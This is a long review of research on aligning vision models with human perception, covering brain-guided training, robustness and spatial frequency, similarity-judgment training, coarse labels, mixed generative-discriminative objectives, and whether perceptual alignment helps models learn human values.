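An image can be split into coarse patterns, such as the outline of a cat, and fine ones, such as its fur. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image, so fine patterns have high frequencies. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly change the high frequencies. Training a network on recordings from neurons that respond mainly to coarse patterns could therefore make it robust by getting it to ignore fine ones, much as blurring the images would.

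The 2023 study by Li and colleagues supports this explanation, most strongly for mice. They combined the coarse content of one picture with the fine detail of another, varied the frequency that divided the two, and found the dividing frequency at which a network was equally likely to name either picture. A lower dividing frequency means the network needs less of the coarse picture to name it over the other. As a fraction of the highest frequency in the image, it was 0.371 for the mouse-trained network and 0.528 for its ordinary counterpart. The difference was smaller for the monkey-trained network, at 0.376 compared with 0.426 for its counterpart.

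The animals' eyesight fits this pattern. At the image sizes used in the two experiments, a typical mouse V1 neuron responds most strongly to patterns of about 2.7 cycles per image, and a typical monkey V1 neuron to about 16.3. Applying a fixed blur to images before they entered a network also made it more robust, without any brain data. The researchers conclude that a preference for coarse patterns is the main source of the robustness, but suspect that monkey V1 supplies other robust features.

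Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) started from robustness instead. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, they found that units in robust networks prefer spatial frequencies closer to those of monkey V1 neurons than units in other networks do. Robustness and frequency preference again seem to be correlated, but this doesn't show that the preference causes the robustness.

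Shao, Ren and colleagues tested that directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026). They first attacked the fMRI-guided networks and measured how much of each successful perturbation lay in each frequency band, assuming that an attack concentrates on whatever the network is most sensitive to. Networks guided by later brain areas relied more on the coarsest patterns (below 3.5 cycles per image) and on a middle band (28 to 56 cycles) that earlier research had found critical for human object recognition. Across the guided and control networks, gains in robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on the middle band and 0.87 with reliance on the coarsest band.

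The researchers then trained new networks to prefer these bands without any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training photographs, they left only the chosen band intact. In the other bands, they kept the strength of each frequency but scrambled where its light and dark parts fell, which destroys the shapes. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band. Relying more on the middle band made them less robust, and altering more photographs made this worse. Training towards the middle and coarsest bands together also reduced robustness. The near-perfect correlation for the middle band therefore does not show that relying on that band caused the gains.

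A preference for coarse patterns improved robustness modestly or not at all. For a fair comparison, the researchers trained two coarse-preferring networks in nearly the same way as the fMRI-guided networks. One shifted about twice as far towards coarse patterns as the guided networks, yet it was no more robust than any of them. The other shifted up to four times as far and was as robust as the network guided by LO, an area in the middle of the ranking. Learning to ignore fine detail can therefore provide some of the benefit of brain data, but the guided networks' shift was too small to explain most of their gains.

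A conference abstract by the same group, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (2026), makes the stronger claim that neither preference improved robustness in any condition. The difference may come from the method, since the abstract describes filtering the images and adding noise. Filtering brought no gain in the full paper either, perhaps because it shifted the networks' preferences less cleanly than scrambling did.

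Smoothing therefore remains a good explanation for the mouse results but not for the fMRI results. It could also explain the EEG results, since Guo and colleagues had no matched smoothing control. The fMRI evidence comes from one small network design and 50 categories, and a preference learned from altered photographs may work differently from one built into the brain's wiring.

"Smoothing" can also mean making a network's output change more gradually as the image changes. The fMRI-guided networks had smoother outputs than ordinary ones. The 2024 study compared them with networks smoothed by weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. At similar smoothness, the guided networks were better at resisting perturbations made for an ordinary network, so smoother outputs don't explain the whole advantage either.

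*Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 revision of that study, proposes a different cause. In later visual areas, the responses to each category are more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary. Networks that learned only this geometry from the brain showed the same broad ranking of robustness. If compact categories produce the robustness, a target with the same geometry might work equally well without coming from a brain.

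### Whether brain training brings agreement with people

The mouse and EEG experiments tested only robustness. Networks that resist tiny perturbations as people do share one human invariance, but Reznik and colleagues showed that such networks can still classify unfamiliar pictures differently from people.

The 2024 fMRI study also tested the networks on objects with swapped textures. The guided networks followed shape more often than ordinary ones, especially when guided by a later brain area. The weight-decay networks did not match those guided by later areas. People also follow shape, so the guided networks were closer to people in this respect. But shape bias doesn't measure whether the networks fail on the same images as people.

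In a more direct test from 2022, described by Guo and colleagues, Joel Dapello and others trained networks to match recordings from monkeys' IT cortex. The networks became more robust and their errors became more like people's, as the hypothesis predicts. The other recording experiments didn't measure whether errors became more like people's, so they don't replicate that finding.

### Front ends that resemble visual areas

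Researchers can also design a network's first stages to resemble the brain, without training it on recordings. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, did this for V1 and reported better results on a combined test of adversarial attacks and common image distortions. The VOne models use this design, but their robustness is hard to verify. VOneAlexNet's metamers were also less recognizable than LowpassAlexNet's.

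In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) extended the idea to later visual areas. They trained three successive stages of an AlexNet to correspond to V1, V2 and V4, using short artificial videos that pan and zoom across a photograph, without brain recordings or labels. Each stage learned to respond similarly to neighbouring frames of the same video and differently to different videos. The first stage compared 2 frames at a time, the second 4 and the third 8, and each later stage also covered a larger part of the image. No error signal passed between stages.

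To compute the loss, the researchers scaled each response to a length of 1 and averaged the responses within a video. They put the averages for all the videos into a table, C, and minimized

loss = −(sum of the singular values of C)

Singular values measure how far the averages extend in independent directions. Suppose there are two videos. If the responses to each are perfectly stable and the two averages are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and their sum is 2. If both videos produce the same stable response, the sum is 1.41. If the averages are at right angles but the responses within each video vary enough to shorten each average to 0.5, the sum is 1. The loss therefore rewards a stage for ignoring small movements and for telling scenes apart.

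The resulting network predicted neurons in monkey V1, V2 and V4 better than an AlexNet trained on labels, and about as well as an adversarially trained one. The researchers then froze the first one, two or three stages and trained the remaining layers to name objects. They tested these classifiers on the distorted and restyled pictures that Geirhos and others had used in 2021 to compare models with people. As a control, they froze the same number of stages with random weights. "Same outcome" in the table means that the model and a person were both right or both wrong:

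| Network | Accuracy | Same outcome as people | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1-like front end | 46.1% | 61.5% | 0.172 |
| Random, one stage frozen | 43.9% | 60.1% | 0.173 |
| V2-like front end | 48.5% | 63.1% | 0.186 |
| Random, two stages frozen | 39.5% | 57.2% | 0.169 |
| V4-like front end | 45.3% | 60.7% | 0.165 |
| Random, three stages frozen | 32.8% | 52.2% | 0.136 |
| AlexNet trained on labels | 43.4% | 59.7% | 0.165 |
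| Adversarially trained AlexNet | 39.1% | 57.3% | 0.176 |

The network with the V2-like front end did best on all three measures, although it was substantially less accurate than the label-trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs. Its advantage in error consistency, which corrects for accuracy, was small (0.186 compared with 0.165). Even a network with a random first stage scored 0.173.

These results don't show that V2 matters more than V4 for human-like behaviour, because the V4-like network had more frozen stages and so fewer layers that could learn to name objects. Relative to each network's own random control, the V4-like front end raised error consistency by 0.029, the V2-like one by 0.017 and the V1-like one not at all. But the random control with three frozen stages did so poorly that the V4-like network had more room to improve on it.

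Differences unrelated to the brain could also explain part of the improvement over the label-trained AlexNet. The new network blurs its internal maps slightly before shrinking them, to reduce aliasing, and the standard AlexNet doesn't. Half of the frames in its training videos contained random noise, as do some of the test pictures, so the front end had already been trained on one of the test distortions. The random front ends presumably share the blur but had no such training. A fairer control would train the first stages on the same noisy frames with an objective that doesn't make them resemble visual cortex. Yerxa and colleagues didn't test their classifiers with adversarial attacks, so we don't know whether the gain in agreement comes with a gain in adversarial robustness.

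## Training models on human similarity judgments, and other changes of objective

Most of the experiments with brain recordings measured robustness and left open whether the trained networks agreed better with people. Some researchers instead train models directly on people's judgments. Others change only what a model has to learn, such as how many categories it must tell apart, and check whether it then agrees better with people.

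### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The choice shows which two the person finds most alike, without a rating scale that people might use differently. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two pictures as the probability that people will pair them across many third pictures. THINGS, a widely used dataset, contains 4.7 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. People who judge the same three pictures agree only about two thirds of the time. Guessing matches a person's choice one third of the time, so a model's score can range only from about 33% to 67%.

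A model can make the same choice from its representations. One measure of how similar it finds two pictures is their dot product, which multiplies the two activities of each unit and adds up the results. The model pairs the two most similar pictures and leaves out the third. Suppose a model has only two features, one for being an animal and one for green, leafy texture, and represents three photographs as

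lizard = (1, 2), fern = (0, 2), dog = (1, 0)

The similarity of the lizard and the fern is 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. For the lizard and the dog it is 1, and for the fern and the dog it is 0. The model therefore leaves out the dog, where most people would probably leave out the fern. A standard formula turns the similarities into probabilities:

P(dog is the odd one out) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 94%

Doubling the first feature and halving the second changes the pictures to (2, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The lizard and the dog now have a similarity of 4, and the model leaves out the fern with the same 94% confidence. The adjustment gives more weight to the fact that lizards and dogs are animals, which the model already represented, so it adds no information.

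Real models have this problem too. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that ViT-B, a self-attention classifier, represents lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they share textures, colours or backgrounds.

### A teacher fitted to human choices

Reweighting a model's features to match human judgments can make the model worse at other tasks. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), a 2023 method called gLocal, also from Muttenthaler's group, maintained or slightly improved performance on other tasks by changing the broad arrangement of a model's representations while preserving relations between close neighbours. DreamSim, from the same year, retrained the vision models themselves on people's judgments of image similarity. In 2024 Sundaram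 and others found that models retrained in this way were better at counting objects, finding a particular object in other images and identifying which pixels belong to an object.

The 2025 study also retrained whole networks, but those trained on the THINGS choices alone overfitted because there were too few photographs. They predicted people's choices less well than networks trained by the study's main method, and in almost all cases they became worse at learning ImageNet categories from a single example. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore fitted one model to people's choices and used it to produce many more judgments.

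They started with SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and applied a linear map to its representations:

x′ = Wx + b

They chose W and b so that the model's probabilities matched people's. A single answer about three pictures doesn't show how much people would disagree, so a statistical model first estimated this from all the answers. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling, to protect fine distinctions such as those between dog breeds. The map raised SigLIP's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%.

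The researchers then used this fitted teacher to sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for every possible pairing. Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities:

loss = mismatch with the teacher's probabilities + λ × (change in the student's weights)²

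The second term is meant to preserve what a student model has already learned. The students had originally been trained with labels, with captions or on images alone. After the new training, they agreed with people on 59 to 63% of the THINGS choices, although some had started barely above chance.

For a new test, called Levels, the researchers collected judgments from 473 people on three kinds of question. The three pictures could come from three different categories, all from one category, or two from one category and one from another. Five people judged each set, and a model scored a point when it matched their majority. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the longer preprint of the same study, included an important control, in which students learned from SigLIP without the map fitted to people:

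| Model | Three categories | One category | Two from one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, before | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-B, unfitted teacher | 56.2% | 57.0% | 91.7% |
| ViT-B, fitted teacher | 67.7% | 60.0% | 94.0% |
| DINOv2, before | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| DINOv2, unfitted teacher | 49.4% | 55.3% | 88.5% |
| DINOv2, fitted teacher | 68.6% | 62.2% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
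| One person against the other four | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose model from 2025.

The human judgments clearly accounted for some of the gain, but not all of it. Of ViT-B's 32-point improvement on pictures from three categories, 20 points came from copying SigLIP before it was fitted to human judgments. Even those 20 points may reflect how people group things, because SigLIP had learned from captions. DINOv2 got worse when it copied the unfitted SigLIP, so its improvement depended on the fitting.

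Some of the retrained models scored higher than people did, but this doesn't make them more typical than any person. A model that always gives the most popular answer, such as "lion" for the ambiguous animal that seven people in ten call a lion, agrees with people more often than they agree with one another. One would therefore expect a model that has learned the most popular answers to score slightly above the human level.

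### What the judgments changed besides similarity

The retrained models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. People took longer over pictures on which they disagreed, so the researchers used response time as a sign of human uncertainty. For pictures from three different categories, the correlation between response time and the models' uncertainty rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. (The supplement describes the final values as close to 0.4.) The training never used response times, so this correlation is better evidence than the accuracies that the same questions are difficult for models and people.

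Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the models on tasks that have correct answers. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when the models had to learn new categories from one example each. It also improved when the models learned "dog" from some breeds and had to recognize others. On ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that people recognize but models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

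In the control for the one-example results, students of the unfitted teacher improved nearly as much as students of the fitted one. This weakens the paper's claim that the results show a benefit of human-aligned representations, and the researchers attribute the gains "in large part" to the teacher model and the training method. Fitting the teacher to people still helped slightly in 80 of 110 comparisons.

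The training did not consistently improve some human invariances. SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognizing corrupted photographs and artistic renditions such as sketches. The training also barely changed how well models matched people's judgments of which of two distorted image patches looked more like an original. DINOv1, an older model trained without labels, became slightly worse at this for one group of distortions. That test used the models' early layers, which the training did not target directly. A model can thus learn how people group objects without learning how much they notice distortions such as blur.

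The preprint's comparison of its retrained ViT-B with ordinary and adversarially trained versions from a published survey suggests the same. On ImageNet-A, the ordinary version scored 11.3%, the adversarially trained one 8.8% and the one trained on human-like similarity 15.2%. On artistic renditions, the scores were 32.8%, 50.7% and 40.2%, respectively. The baselines come from a different research group, so small differences mean little, but the two methods seem to improve different abilities.

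*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) treats broad and fine similarity as separate kinds of alignment because different measures capture different properties of human perception. It found that models' agreement with people on broad similarity was strongly correlated with how interpretable the models were to people. The overlap between the image regions that models and people rely on was not significantly correlated with interpretability.

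### Eight labels instead of a thousand

Ordinary classifiers may do badly on broad similarity because their training penalizes them as much for calling a beagle a dalmatian as for calling it a teapot. Nothing in the objective directly rewards placing dogs nearer to fish than to crockery. ViT-L, the largest classifier that Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained, initially matched people's answers on 93.7% of questions with two pictures from one category, but on only 35.5% of questions with three different categories, which is close to guessing.

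Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, changed only the training labels. They took an existing model's representations of ImageNet photographs, such as CLIP's, and found the direction along which the photographs varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along this direction gave two classes. Splitting them along the next direction as well gave four, and a third split gave eight, up to a maximum of 64. With eight classes, for example, photographs above the median on the first and third directions and below it on the second form one class.

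They then trained networks from scratch on the same photographs, using either these labels or the usual 1,000. They compared each network with people or brains by measuring how closely the two agreed on which pairs of images or objects were most alike. This method fits no weights to the human or brain data.

Networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar as the 1,000-class network to high-level visual cortex in eight people and two monkeys. They also agreed substantially better than the 1,000-class network with the THINGS judgments, and the eight-class network was closer to human judgments for 82% of the objects. Networks trained with coarse labels on 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, also agreed with people better than a 1,000-class network trained on the full set. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and ViT-B showed the same general pattern.

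The eight-class network also scored higher than every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, but Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences for statistical significance. The THINGS task suits such a network because its questions mostly compare objects from different categories, so a network can do well by learning only broad distinctions. Mehta and Bonner did not test agreement within a category, where the distinctions are finer, and they acknowledge that recognizing individual kinds of object requires further learning.

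The agreement could come from CLIP. Each eight-class label carries only three bits of information about a photograph, but what CLIP had learned determined the boundaries between the classes. To check this, the researchers made eight classes from three simple distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes was as similar to the brain as the 1,000-class network and agreed with people more, though it did slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP's classes.

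Coarse labels don't help if they draw the wrong distinctions. Networks trained on labels based on raw pixels were less similar to high-level visual cortex than an untrained network was. Networks trained on labels from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, needed at least ten classes to exceed the 1,000-class network's agreement with people, and at least 57 to exceed its similarity to the brain. The benefit seems to come from broad classes that people also find natural, rather than from having few classes.

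Muttenthaler and colleagues report that networks trained on EcoSet mostly agree with people less than networks trained on ImageNet. Their suggested explanation, that EcoSet has 565 categories rather than 1,000, conflicts with the result above. Their table is also evenly divided, with the EcoSet network ahead in six of twelve comparisons, including three of the four about broad categories. EcoSet and ImageNet contain different photographs, whereas Mehta and Bonner kept the photographs the same, so their experiment is the better test of whether the number of categories matters.

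### Recognizing images and modelling them

Another way to change the objective is to combine discriminative training, which teaches a network which label goes with an image, with generative training, which teaches it which images are probable. Earlier comparisons of the two usually involved networks that also differed in design, size and training data. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) avoided these differences by using joint energy-based models, in which a single network learns both tasks.

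A classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(label given image) = e^(score for that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

Adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, and a joint energy-based model uses this freedom to store how probable the image itself is. Suppose there are two labels. Scores of 4 and 2 give the first label a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 1 and −1. But the sum in the denominator is 62 in the first case and 3.1 in the second, so the model treats the first image as 20 times as probable. Training maximizes

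α × (generative term) + (1 − α) × (discriminative term)

after rescaling the terms to have comparable influence. At α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at α = 1 it learns only about images.

The researchers trained 11 models across this range and compared them with people on six benchmarks. The best setting was always between the extremes:

| Benchmark | Best α |
|---|---|
| Image regions used to recognize an object | about 0.3 |
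| Glossiness of surfaces | 0.5 |
| Similarity of distorted image patches | 0.6 |
| Error consistency on altered images | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape bias | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Spread of people's answers to ambiguous images | 0.8 |

A 2021 study found that a generative network predicted people's judgments of gloss better than a classifier did. Chang Ortega and colleagues held the design constant and found that the pure classifier did better than the purely generative model, and that a mixture did better than both. The generative network's advantage in the 2021 study probably came from other differences between the networks.

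Neither extreme ever won, but this is weak evidence because it could easily happen by chance. If the best of the 11 settings were random, it would fall between the extremes 9 times out of 11 on each benchmark, and on all six about 30% of the time. It is more persuasive that most of the best settings were near the middle. The purely generative model also could not have won at least three of the benchmarks, because they require choosing labels, which it never learns to do. The comparison with the pure classifier is more useful, and the mixtures beat it on all six.

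The best setting also depends on the judgment. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that identifying the informative parts of an object depends more on categories, while recognizing ambiguity depends more on knowing what images usually look like. They call this explanation post hoc, but if it is right, no single mixture will match people best in every respect. Even the best mixtures fell short of people, with a shape bias of nearly 70% compared with about 96%, and their errors resembled people's less than the errors of large image generators such as Stable Diffusion did.

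### Blur as a rival explanation

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler change, low-pass filtering, which blurs images. According to Chang Ortega and colleagues' summary, filtering the images that go into an ordinary classifier partly reproduces the apparent advantages of generative models in shape bias and agreement with people.

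Blur could therefore account for some of the benefit of mixed training. Chang Ortega and colleagues repeatedly adjusted images of objects with swapped textures to make them more probable under the model. In models with enough generative training, the adjustments weakened fine texture, preserved overall shape and increased shape bias. Blurring the images beforehand might have much the same effect, so a pure classifier with blurred inputs would be a useful control.

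Too much filtering, like too much mixed training, can probably reduce agreement with human judgments. *From Images to Perception* (2025) trained a network modelled on early vision to reconstruct images, without using any human judgments. The network's responses correlated strongly with people's judgments of image quality and distortion, and the correlation was strongest at the stage corresponding to V1. Moderate blur and noise during training increased the agreement, but too much of either reduced it.

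Blur is less likely to explain the gains in broad similarity. A blurred lizard still looks more like a fern than like a dog, and grouping the lizard with the dog depends on knowing that both are animals.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Many comparisons between models and people first fit a linear map from the model to human choices, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with their teacher model. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this method can identify the correct model when it is known in advance.

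They fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS choices and adjusted each one's randomness until its answers were as variable as people's. They then used one model to simulate human choices and fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch. The model that had generated the data should have predicted new choices best, but with a few thousand training choices it did so less than 20% of the time, where chance was 5%. It did so less than half the time with 100,000 training choices, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million.

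The errors were systematic, and one version of CLIP often came out as the best match when another model had generated the data. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. The models that the fitting had changed most tended to be the hardest to identify.

In the toy example with the lizard, one model represents the three pictures as (1, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 0), and another as (2, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 0). Before fitting, their choices are opposite, and only the second model's match people's. A linear map can turn either representation into the other, so after fitting they predict people's choices equally well, and we can't tell from their scores which one had human-like weights before fitting.

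Without any fitting, models were easier to tell apart but predicted human choices much less accurately. Avitan and Golan also used the method to identify only how a model had been trained. With a larger set of 30 models and 4.2 million choices, it correctly distinguished training on labels, on images alone and on images with text 73.7% of the time. A small difference between fitted scores is therefore poor evidence that one objective produces more human-like representations than another. The simulations cover only this behavioural task, and Avitan and Golan caution that the results don't show how serious the problem is for neural data.

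The problem affects the training studies to different degrees. Muttenthaler and colleagues' teacher uses the fitted map to predict people's judgments, which it does well whether or not SigLIP originally resembled people. They measured the students' similarities directly, so the students' high scores don't depend on a further fit. But the scores show only that very different networks can learn to give human-like answers, since the training pushed all of them towards the same target.

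Mehta and Bonner's main comparison also uses no fitted map. When they did fit one to the brain data, the eight-class network only approached the 1,000-class network, and the coarse networks needed 32 classes to match it. The 1,000-class network evidently contained much of the same information but weighted it differently, which the map could correct. Coarse training may therefore mainly change which distinctions a network emphasizes.

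Avitan and Golan recommend testing models on images chosen to make them disagree, as Reznik and colleagues did with robust classifiers. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran such a test on cases where a model trained on human-like similarity disagreed with a comparison model that lacked the human judgments. Every participant agreed more often with the first model.

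## From perception to judgments of quality and value

The last link in the hypothesis is that a model that matches human judgments of similarity can more easily match human judgments of what is good. Only a few experiments have tested this directly. A model that groups a lizard with a dog rather than a fern, as people do, may still differ from them in its judgments of quality.

### One rebuke for many thefts

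Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a robot assistant that learns its owner's values from feedback. The robot steals some candy and the owner disapproves. If the robot groups actions as the owner does, this one rebuke should also steer it away from other thefts it has never tried. Otherwise, it will need many more rebukes and may do real harm before it gets them.

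Gaussian process regression, a standard method for extending known scores to new cases, makes the argument precise:

predicted scores = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the scores the robot has already learned, K holds the similarities among the actions with known scores, and K* holds the similarities between those actions and new ones. With one known action, and 50 as the neutral score, the formula reduces to

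predicted score = 50 + similarity × (known score − 50)

Suppose the owner gives stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper a score of 10, and rates its similarity to refusing to pay a taxi driver at 0.8. A robot with the same sense of similarity predicts a score of 50 + 0.8 × (10 − 50) = 18 for refusing to pay the driver, which is probably about right. A robot that instead rates the theft as 0.8 similar to buying coffee, because both involve coins and a counter, predicts 18 for buying coffee, which is too low.

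Wynn and colleagues show for some simplified cases that the robot's errors grow steadily as its similarities depart from its owner's. Departures in K*, which relates new cases to familiar ones, increase the errors more than equal departures in K. But the derivation measures error against the judgments of a robot that has the owner's sense of similarity, not against the owner's real opinions. The two coincide only if the owner gives similar scores to things that seem similar.

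### What perception leaves open

The formula also supports the case against transfer. Its predictions depend on the scores in y, so reversing every score around 50 reverses every prediction. A person who admires theft and a person who condemns it could have identical similarities. Human-like representations might therefore make a person's values easier to learn, but they don't supply any values, and they would help a system learn cruel values just as quickly.

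Learning what people want can also fail for reasons unrelated to perception, which would affect even a system that saw exactly as people do. Someone who chooses a better-paid job may want the money only for what it buys, but a system that learns from the choice may conclude that money is the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for a simple example that a standard way of learning goals from human choices blends means with ends, and that even a slight blend can lead to behaviour severely at odds with what the person wants. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, add that people differ in what they prefer, and that a system can mistake a feature that merely accompanies the preferred answers, such as their length, for the reason people prefer them.

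Even when a model has settled on a judgment, its answer may not reflect it. In the experiment with false claims about pictures, how readily a model gave in to those claims seemed to depend more on how its developers had trained it to handle disagreement than on its vision.

### Learning categories from a few examples

The claim that human-like representations reduce the number of examples a system needs has some support from image classifiers. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths derive the U-shaped relationship mentioned earlier from a guessing game. Alice sees a new object and Bob doesn't. Bob asks questions such as whether it is more like a chair than a lamp, and Alice answers yes or no. If their senses of similarity conflict on a share ε of such questions, each answer gives Bob

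C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With no conflict, C is 1. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.53, so Bob needs nearly twice as many answers, and at ε = 0.5 the answers are worthless. Beyond that point C rises again, because Bob can reverse every answer and be right more often than not.

The researchers compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They then taught the models the categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, from 1 to 80 examples per category. The five models most aligned with people learned far better than five of average alignment, and the five least aligned also tended to beat the average ones. Accuracy on three collections of unusual images followed the same pattern:

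| Models | Photographs that models tend to get wrong | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most aligned | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Five closest to average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Five least aligned | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

These groups make the relationship look stronger than it is. The figures use the alignment measure that gave the largest contrasts, and across all 491 models the correlations for these collections were only 0.15 to 0.24. Alignment better predicted how well a model learned from a single example, accounting for about 20% of the variation. That link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure alignment. Moral and aesthetic judgments are even less like naming objects.

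The evidence for the U shape is also weaker than the evidence that high alignment helps. In theory, the low point comes where Alice and Bob disagree on half the questions, but the researchers set it at the average alignment of their models when they tested for the curve. Differences between model families could also produce a similar curve. Every model in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well, while almost all the MobileNets had low to medium alignment and learned badly.

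These comparisons also do not show that alignment causes faster learning. Muttenthaler and colleagues found a gain in one-example learning, but most of it did not depend on fitting the teacher to human judgments.

### Learning moral judgments

Wynn and colleagues tested values directly, using sentences instead of images. They adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from an existing collection, including those about the quarter, the taxi and the cup of coffee. Twenty people rated the actions from 0 to 100 for morality, and other groups of 20 rated them for nine other qualities, such as honesty and enjoyability. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions in each pair were. The researchers also obtained similarities for the same pairs from 20 language models.

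They then gave a simple learning program a fixed set of similarities from one model. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions and received a score close to the human rating. These rounds used only 25 of the 50 actions. The program then chose among the other 25 without feedback. The table shows how a model's alignment with people correlated with the program's results for five of the ten qualities. A bad choice is an action that people rated below 50.

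| Quality | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

On new actions, more human-like similarities went with better scores for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was difficulty, and Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because an action's difficulty depends on who does it. From the derivation, we would expect such exceptions wherever people give different scores to similar actions.

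The evidence that alignment makes learning safer is mixed. For morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, the more aligned models led to more bad choices during learning. But these extra choices fell just below the cutoff of 50, and the program made far fewer severely bad ones.

The correlations are also less certain than the paper's p-values suggest. The paper reports p below 0.0001 even for a correlation of 0.075. With only 20 models, a correlation that small could not have a p-value that low, so the calculation apparently counted repeated runs of the same model as separate evidence. None of the models was very human-like, since their similarities correlated with people's at only 0.06 to 0.40. A more capable language model might also have both more human-like similarities and better information about the actions, which could help explain the correlations.

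To address that last problem, the researchers gradually shifted each model's similarities towards the human ones, and the program's results improved for every model. With human similarities, it averaged 71 for morality on new actions, compared with 52 when similarity depended only on the length of each description. This is good evidence that the similarities affected what the program learned. However, human similarities weren't always sufficient. The program made about 3 bad choices in 1,000 on new actions when it used them to learn fairness, but about 410 when it used them to learn compassion.

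It is less clear whether the experiment separates representations from values. People may call two actions similar partly because both seem wrong. If so, the similarities already contain some of the moral judgment that the program has to learn. Recognizing that a cat in dim light is still a cat involves no such judgment.

The effect nearly disappeared when nine chat models played the same game in words. The correlation between alignment and average score was 0.1, so alignment accounted for only 1% of the variation. Developers had already trained these models on human preferences, and most of the models averaged fewer than one immoral choice per game. That left little room for improvement, so a harder task might show a larger effect.

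*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of how training a model on one value affects its choices on others. The researchers took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. They trained four open language models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how each trained model's choices shifted on all 66 in dilemmas where two values conflicted. For each value, they also compared a model's internal activity on responses that support it with its activity on responses that oppose it. The effects of training on one value tended to spread to values with similar activity patterns, with a correlation of about 0.45 (the best possible score was about 0.89). Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted this spread (0.05).

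This supports one premise of the argument for transfer, that a system's representations shape how it extends a lesson about values. But Liu and colleagues compared values within each model and did not measure whether people group them the same way. The four models' groupings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.84, but they could all still differ from the human grouping. If they do, training can have effects that its designers don't expect. The paper cites work in which making models more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

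### Faces in the right order with the wrong scores

Facial attractiveness is a useful test of agreement in taste because human opinion is the only standard. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots to rate 102 photographs of faces from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average). They compared the answers with existing ratings from 2,513 people. The researchers work for Qoves, a company that sells beauty advice, but the human ratings come from another group's public dataset.

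GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash put the faces in much the same order as people did. Their rank correlations with the average human rating were 0.74 to 0.76, and Grok 4.20's was 0.58. A typical person's ratings correlated with everyone else's average at 0.59. The comparison favours the chatbots because the researchers averaged each one's answers over 6 to 41 runs, which removes random variation that remains in a single person's ratings.

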